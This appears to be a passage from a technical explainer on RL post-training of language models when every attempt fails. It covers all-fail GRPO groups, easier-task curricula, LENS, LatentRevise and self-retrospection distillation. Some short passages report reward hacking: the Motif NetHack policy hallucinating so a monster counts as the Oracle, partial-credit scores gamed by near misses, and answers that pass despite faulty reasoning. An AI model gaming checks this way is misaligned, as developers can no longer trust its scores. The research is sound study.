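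A developer could also use reference answers as the threshold itself, by choosing a few barely acceptable answers and having judges compare new answers with them. Because people's choices between answers stayed stable in 2024 while their standards rose, such a threshold should move less than judges' own sense of what is acceptable. Huang and colleagues similarly included one of Nvidia's models in both rounds of their experiment as a fixed reference, which let them compare ratings from different weeks. This didn't give them an acceptance threshold, because nobody had established that the Nvidia model's answers were only just acceptable.

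Removing the drift isn't always right. If users now need better answers, a reward model with a 2023 threshold will approve work they would reject. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting results against both a fixed standard and a current one. For training, this could mean learning the ranking from all the comparisons and the threshold only from recent acceptability judgements.

A single correction for all tasks may also be wrong. On Arena, rejections rose by 3.75 points a month for prompts in Korean and by 1.52 for prompts in Japanese, though some of the difference may be due to different models. Reward models like Rho and Lee's already allow a different threshold for each prompt. But when one kind of prompt has a high rejection rate, the answers may be poor or people may be strict about them, and we can't tell which from votes alone. Reference answers for each main type of task would help.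 The threshold for a summary depends largely on what readers have come to expect, but a proof is valid or invalid whatever they expect. Where a proof checker or test suite exists, developers can use it to set the threshold and ask judges only which failure is closer to correct.

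## What gets learning started when every attempt fails?

With a verifier, nobody has to decide whether an attempt is good enough, and wrong answers fail even when they are persuasive. But most verifiers give every failure the same mark, so a policy that never succeeds can't learn from its marks alone. To get learning started, developers can add easier tasks or try to extract more information from the failures.

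### How often a whole group fails

If 16 attempts at a prompt all score 0, the group's average and every advantage under GRPO are also 0. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because that is 0 too, so the scores have no effect on the policy. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, only that penalty acts, pulling the policy back towards where it started.

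If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is

(1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At a 1% success rate, every attempt fails in 85% of groups of 16, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. It also learns nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeds, so *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the total share of wasted groups as (1 − p)^G + p^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size.

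All-fail groups are common in real training runs. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 attempts per problem. Early in training, nearly 45% of groups contained no success, and about 35% still contained none at the end. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that more than 35% of problems produced no learning signal in runs with a 1.5B and a 7B model.

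Stronger models still produce many wasted groups. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of the same model on programming problems. For the smallest, with 2B parameters, every attempt failed in 98% of groups. For the largest, every attempt failed in only 13% of groups, but every attempt succeeded in another 28%. Counting both kinds, the share of wasted groups was 98%, 39%, 37% and 41% from the smallest model to the largest.

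These shares are much higher than you would expect from the average success rate. If every problem had the same success rate, anywhere between 30% and 70%, fewer than 6% of groups of eight would be uniform. The measured minimum was 37%, because problems differ so much in difficulty. For example, a policy that always solves half its problems and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50% but learns nothing from any group.

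Whether success is rare or absent makes a large difference. A lone success in a group gets a very large advantage, so the few groups that contain one have a strong effect. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* includes a proof that this makes up for their rarity on average. The expected GRPO update is the gradient of the success rate multiplied by a factor that stays between 1.9 and 3.9 for groups of 16. The gradient shrinks as success gets rarer, and estimating it reliably takes many more attempts, but the policy still moves in the right direction on average.

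*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two runs that show the difference between no reward and infrequent reward. In the first, a model trained for 156 steps on a task far beyond its ability and received exactly zero reward throughout. In the second, a 32B model trained on competition mathematics and received zero reward on 70% of the steps. Verma nearly stopped that run too, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. Verma now checks before training that some early groups contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance when to give up if none do.

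### Four methods that stayed at zero

The clearest experiment on a policy with no successes comes from *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025). The task uses a graph with several branches running out from a central point. The model gets a scrambled list of which points are connected, along with the centre and the tip of one branch, and has to write out the path between them. The hard version has ten branches with ten points each. The verifier accepts only the complete correct path.

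The puzzle requires no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. A model can solve it by following one branch to its end, going back if that end is wrong, and trying the next branch. In the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved about 20% of puzzles with three branches of three points but never produced a correct path for the hard puzzles.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods:

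- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread, served as the ordinary method.
- VinePPO scores each step of an attempt separately, by how much the step improves the policy's chance of success.
- Rewarding Progress also scores steps, but estimates the chance of success with a second model, called the prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the policy for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage varied attempts.

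All four methods learned the easy puzzles but stayed at zero on the hard ones. The two that score steps are slower, so the researchers trained them about five times as long as the others, but their scores stayed at zero.

The failure of the step scores is the most instructive, because developers often recommend them for tasks with rare success. VinePPO estimates the value of a partial attempt by having the policy finish it several times, here three, and counting the successes. The advantage of a step is then

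value after the step − value before the step.

If the policy can't finish the puzzle from either point, the step's score is 0 − 0, so a step towards the right branch gets the same score as a step away from it. The method produces many scores per attempt, but they are all zero if the policy never succeeds.

To fix this, Prakash and Buvanesh tried two better provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. About half of the steps now had non-zero scores with the first prover, and about 60% with the second. The policy still didn't learn, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the provers solved puzzles too differently from the policy, so a step that helped a prover was not necessarily one the policy could build on.

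This result suggests that a finer ranking of failures may not be enough to get learning started. The scores came from models that could do the task and contained information about progress, but the policy couldn't use it. However, the result covers only one kind of ranking and one small model, and the collapse into repetition suggests unstable training as much as an uninformative signal.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also became unstable. It multiplies each update by a weight that grows very large when failure is nearly certain, so very large updates pushed the policy away from its own answers. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference policy prevented the collapse, but the success rate stayed at zero.

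### Which easier tasks help

A much simpler change worked. Prakash and Buvanesh kept the ordinary method but replaced half of the training puzzles with easier ones that had five branches of five points. The model learned the easier puzzles and then began to solve the hard ones.

The second prover, trained on an equal mixture of five-by-five and ten-by-ten puzzles, solved about 85% of the ten-by-ten puzzles. Much of that success came from transfer, since the same kind of model trained only on five-by-five puzzles, the first prover, solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten puzzles. Success is therefore already common when a model trained on easy puzzles starts on hard ones.

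Two other kinds of easy puzzle didn't help at all:

| Puzzles mixed with the hard ones | What the model learned | Hard puzzles solved? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 points | A method that also works on larger graphs | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 points | To try two branches and then answer | No |
| 5 branches of 2 points | To look up the answer in the list of connections | No |
| All three of these | A method that also works on larger graphs | Yes |

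In both failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Each easy puzzle had a shortcut. The model didn't need to search systematically when there were only two branches, or to follow a path when each branch had only two points. The useful puzzles were small enough for the model to solve sometimes, but large enough to require the same method as the hard ones.

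It is hard to know in advance which easy tasks have this property, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in all the easy tasks available. The last row of the table partly supports this. The mixture included the five-by-five puzzles, which were already known to work, so the result shows that unhelpful easy tasks do little harm, but not that a large mixture will contain a helpful one.

These shortcuts resemble the earlier example of the robot that never lets go of its cup. The verifier's marks were correct, but training on the wrong tasks can also produce the wrong behavior.

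### Curricula for problems beyond the model's reach

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by how many attempts a model needs before its first success, because the number of branches can't be set directly in real problems. They sampled up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem and sorted the problems into five levels, from those solved at the first attempt to those not solved at all.

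They then ran three rounds of training. In each round, a teacher model wrote solutions to ten problems that the student solved only after about 32 attempts and ten that were just beyond its ability. The student imitated these solutions through SFT, then trained with GRPO on a wider range of problems, chosen so that enough of them would produce some successes. After each round, the researchers measured difficulty again, because the student could now solve some problems that it couldn't before.

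Five models each attempted 560 problems. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed all 256 attempts at a problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these at least once in 256 attempts. The curriculum raised the average share of problems solved at least once by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training with a verifier lowered it by 0.5.

Some of the 226 newly solved cases were probably luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 46% of the time, so it can look impossible in one test and solvable in the next. Luck can also have the opposite effect, and the counts imply that 38 cases went from solved to unsolved. The net improvement of 188 cases is still large. The benefit also varied, and Qwen3-8B solved more problems with ordinary training than with the curriculum on two of the three test sets.

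The curriculum doesn't isolate the effect of easier tasks, because it also includes the teacher's solutions. Twenty solutions per round is far fewer than in normal SFT, but they targeted the problems where the student most needed help. Cai and colleagues say reinforcement learning alone has little basis for finding a solution method that never appears in the student's attempts. On the star graphs, though, reinforcement learning evidently did find one, with only easier puzzles to learn from. The difference may be that a search procedure for a small graph also works on a large one, while a competition problem may need an idea that can't be learned from easier problems.

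Developers can also make more attempts at hard problems. The method in *Train Less, Learn More* makes eight attempts at each problem and, if all fail, adds two at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This increased the share of problems with at least one success by 26%. Luo and colleagues save successful attempts so they can reuse them as examples when every attempt in a later group fails. Both methods make better use of rare successes, but neither helps with a problem that the policy never solves.

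For groups where every attempt still fails, *Train Less, Learn More* replaces the average score of 0 with an estimate of the success rate that is never zero. After eight failures the estimate is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.1, so every attempt gets an advantage of −0.1 before any scaling. This updates the policy without favouring any attempt over another. If the policy always fails, these updates cancel on average, as they do for CoRPO below its threshold.

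### Penalizing the confident mistakes

To learn from an all-fail group, a method has to treat some failures differently from others. Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, does this without a judge by penalizing a wrong answer more if the policy was more likely to give it.

They derive the penalty by treating the policy as a reward model. Suppose a question has a certain number of equally good right answers, and let D be 1 divided by that number. An ideal policy gives each right answer probability D and every wrong answer probability zero. So if the policy gives an answer probability π, the ratio π/D can serve as its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Fitting this estimate to the verifier's marks by maximum likelihood gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of

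−π / (D − π).

A wrong answer with an estimated 50% chance of being right gets −1, and one with an estimated 10% chance gets about −0.11.

In practice, the probability of a long answer is tiny and depends mainly on its length, so Feng and colleagues use the average probability per word instead (a geometric mean over the answer's tokens). When every attempt fails, the marks contain no information about D, and they set it to twice the highest confidence in the group. They also divide the penalties by the group size, so that right answers always come out ahead in mixed groups. For four wrong answers, this gives:

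| Confidence | Reward | Minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.250 | −0.092 |
| 0.6 | −0.150 | +0.008 |
| 0.6 | −0.150 | +0.008 |
| 0.4 | −0.083 | +0.075 |

Training then divides the values in the last column by four, because Feng and colleagues consider this signal weaker than a verifier's mark. The failure in which the policy was least confident gets positive credit, but it may be either a new approach worth trying again or garbled text. LENS can't distinguish the two, since it ranks failures by how unusual they are for the policy, not by how close they are to being right. It mainly makes the policy's attempts more varied.

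LENS seems to help a little. Averaged over two runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 56.6% of MATH benchmark problems with LENS, compared with 54.1% with GRPO. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures were 68.6% and 67.1%. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts also rose by about two to three points for both models. The gains were largest on the hardest problems.

LENS also changes the rewards of wrong answers in mixed groups, so Feng and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Llama with a different training set. GRPO scored 56.9%. Changing only the mixed groups raised the score to 57.4%, changing only the all-fail groups raised it to 58.1%, and changing both raised it to 58.6%. Each score comes from a single run and the differences are small, but the results suggest that most of the improvement came from the all-fail groups, which GRPO ignores.

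More than half of the groups in these runs contained at least one success, even at the start. A policy with that many successes learns a lot from them, and spreading out its failures may help it find a few more. If it had no successes, LENS would still make its attempts more varied, but nothing would guide them toward success.

### Preferences that reward progress

A judge can rank failed attempts by how far they got, which confidence doesn't measure. In a study by Christiano and colleagues, people ranked attempts at the racing game Enduro this way.

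*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people with a language model and tested the approach on NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game in which useful rewards are far apart. The language model compared pairs of short messages that the game shows to describe events, and chose the one that suggested better play. *Motif* trained a reward model on these choices, then trained a policy on the learned reward. Trained on this reward alone, the policy got a higher game score than one trained to maximize the score itself. Combining the learned reward with the game's own reward also led to progress on tasks where earlier methods had made none without demonstrations.

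One of those tasks was to find a character called the Oracle. The policy learned to make its own character hallucinate, which changes how monsters appear, so that another monster could look like the Oracle and count as a success. Preferences had supplied the missing early signal, and with that signal the policy learned to exploit a fault in the final check.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for simulated robots. A model that can interpret images chooses which of two pictures of a scene is closer to a written goal, such as an open drawer. The method leaves out of training any pairs in which the model detects no difference.

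In these tasks, progress is visible before any attempt succeeds. A half-open drawer shows more progress than a closed one, and a player deeper in the dungeon has usually done something right. Early progress was much harder to see in Montezuma's Revenge, where Ibarz and colleagues needed demonstrations.

A developer can also write partial credit into the verifier, for example by giving a program points for each test it passes. Verma recommends this for tasks where all the attempts in a group get the same score, because two wrong attempts can then score differently. Verma also warns that when a score has more levels, there are more ways to raise it without solving the task. That risk is greatest when a common near miss scores nearly as high as a success, as in the example from Shang and colleagues.

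### Repairing a failed attempt

A failed solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps before the mistake. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) try to turn such an attempt into a success and then train on the result.

LatentRevise takes the first 80% of a failed attempt and lets the model rewrite the end. It first changes how the model reads the part it keeps by adjusting the numbers that represent each word in ten small steps, without changing the model itself. The adjustments aim to make the correct final answer more likely, make the original failed ending less likely, and keep the text close to ordinary language. Each step moves the numbers towards those of a real word. The model then writes a new ending, and the method keeps the attempt only if it reaches the right answer. Finally, it converts the adjusted numbers back into words.

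Guo and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts. There were 6,580 of these for a 1.5B model, or 47% of the training set, and 3,642 for an 8B model, or 26%. In a test with the smaller model, LatentRevise produced at least one correct solution for about 40% of its failed problems. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Method | 1.5B: right at first attempt | 1.5B: right at least once in 32 | 8B: right at first attempt | 8B: right at least once in 32 |
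|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts, with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

LatentRevise did best in every column, and for the smaller model it took less time than GRPO with 16 attempts (7.2 hours against 9.6). But at the first attempt it beat the larger groups by only 0.4 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

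The method depends much more on the correct answer than on the failure. When Guo and colleagues removed the push towards the correct answer, the smaller model solved only 39.6% of the problems in 32 attempts, worse than with no training. When they removed the push away from the failed ending, it still solved 50.5%. So the failed attempt is useful mainly as a starting point, though pushing the model away from its ending adds a few points.

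Steering a solution towards a known answer also carries some risk. The check covers only the final answer, which the adjustments were designed to produce, so a solution may pass even if its reasoning is faulty. Guo and colleagues restricted the adjustments to directions of real words because the model could otherwise encode the answer in numbers that don't correspond to any text. Without this restriction, performance collapsed to 26.1%.

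### Learning to predict what will go wrong

Self-Retrospection Distillation (SRD) uses failures differently. After a failed attempt, a copy of the model is given the whole attempt and the correct answer, and generates an assessment of what could go wrong on this task. SRD trains the original model to predict the same pitfalls from the task description alone, by moving its word probabilities closer to the copy's. It adds this objective to the ordinary loss as a small extra term, so the model still trains on the verifier's marks.

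An all-fail group provides as many of these lessons as any other group. The most striking result comes from the 2B model, which failed every attempt in 98% of groups. With ordinary training, its success rate on the training problems never exceeded 1.6% and ended at 0.0%. With SRD and the same number of attempts, it reached 60.6%.

The 2B model did sometimes succeed. If all problems were equally hard and groups had eight attempts, a 98% share of all-fail groups would mean about one success in 400 attempts. That is too few for GRPO to learn from reliably, but SRD only had to make success somewhat more common before the verifier's marks became useful again. The 60.6% was also measured on training problems. The larger models were tested on new problems, where SRD raised the average score of a 4B model trained with GRPO from 46.2% to 56.3% in mathematics and from 36.9% to 45.2% in programming.

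It isn't clear why learning to predict pitfalls should make a model better at avoiding them. SRD doesn't require the model to write out its predictions before starting a task. When Zhang and colleagues had four trained models do so on household tasks in a text game, only one improved noticeably. The same network predicts pitfalls and attempts the task, so practice at one presumably changes the other. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote more about its plan and the structure of the problem, and wrote out less calculation.

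The correct answer may again account for much of the improvement. The copy that judges with hindsight is given this answer, so its predictions can reflect what the task requires as well as what went wrong. Testing a version without the correct answer would show how much a policy can learn from its failures alone. Access to the answer does not guarantee improvement, though. In the LatentRevise experiments, a different method that gave a copy of the model the answer lowered the smaller model's first-attempt accuracy from 16.1% to 7.1%.

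### No successes or only a few

The methods were tested on policies that failed to very different degrees, and they need different kinds of help.

| Method | Help beyond the verifier's marks | Successes before the remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier graphs | Easier tasks of the right kind | None throughout training | About 85% of hard puzzles solved |
| Curriculum of Cai and colleagues | 20 teacher solutions per round | None in 256 attempts on the hardest problems | 226 of 538 cases became solvable |
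| LatentRevise, 1.5B model | Correct answers | None in 32 attempts at each training problem | First-attempt accuracy from 16.1% to 18.1% |
| SRD, 2B model | Correct answers | None in 98% of groups | Training success from 0.0% to 60.6% |
| LENS, Llama 8B | None | None in up to 45% of groups | Accuracy 2.5 points above GRPO |

The results aren't comparable across rows because the tasks and measures differ. The third column is more useful. "None in 32 attempts" doesn't rule out occasional success, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail 32 times in a row 19% of the time. Even 256 failures only make a success rate above about 1% unlikely. In the GRPO runs that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, larger groups improved the smaller model, presumably because some of the "impossible" problems were just difficult.

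Only the star-graph experiment shows a policy that found no success during a whole training run and then learned the task. Easier tasks made this possible, while methods that tried to extract more from the failures didn't work. LENS, the one method in the table that uses failures without any outside help, was tested under the mildest conditions and gave a modest gain. When Yao and colleagues trained on pairs of wrong answers, the policy also had some success from the start, with a lowest initial rate of 2.7%, on biographies.

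So the evidence favours easier tasks when success is truly absent, though it comes mainly from one puzzle and one small model. Nobody has tested on that puzzle whether a plain ranking of failures would also work. One easy test would be to prefer whichever failed attempt follows the correct path for longer, then compare the result with the five-by-five mixture. Because the ranking would come from the correct path, judges' mistakes wouldn't affect the result.

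Easier tasks aren't always available. If a problem has a known solution, developers can make an easier version by starting the policy partway through that solution, an approach from earlier work that Cai and colleagues mention. The policy first learns to finish the last few steps and then starts further back. An unsolved research problem has neither a known solution nor a known answer that LatentRevise or SRD could use. Developers can still collect related problems that the policy sometimes solves, and they can have a judge rank its failed attempts, though the judge probably can't solve the problem either.
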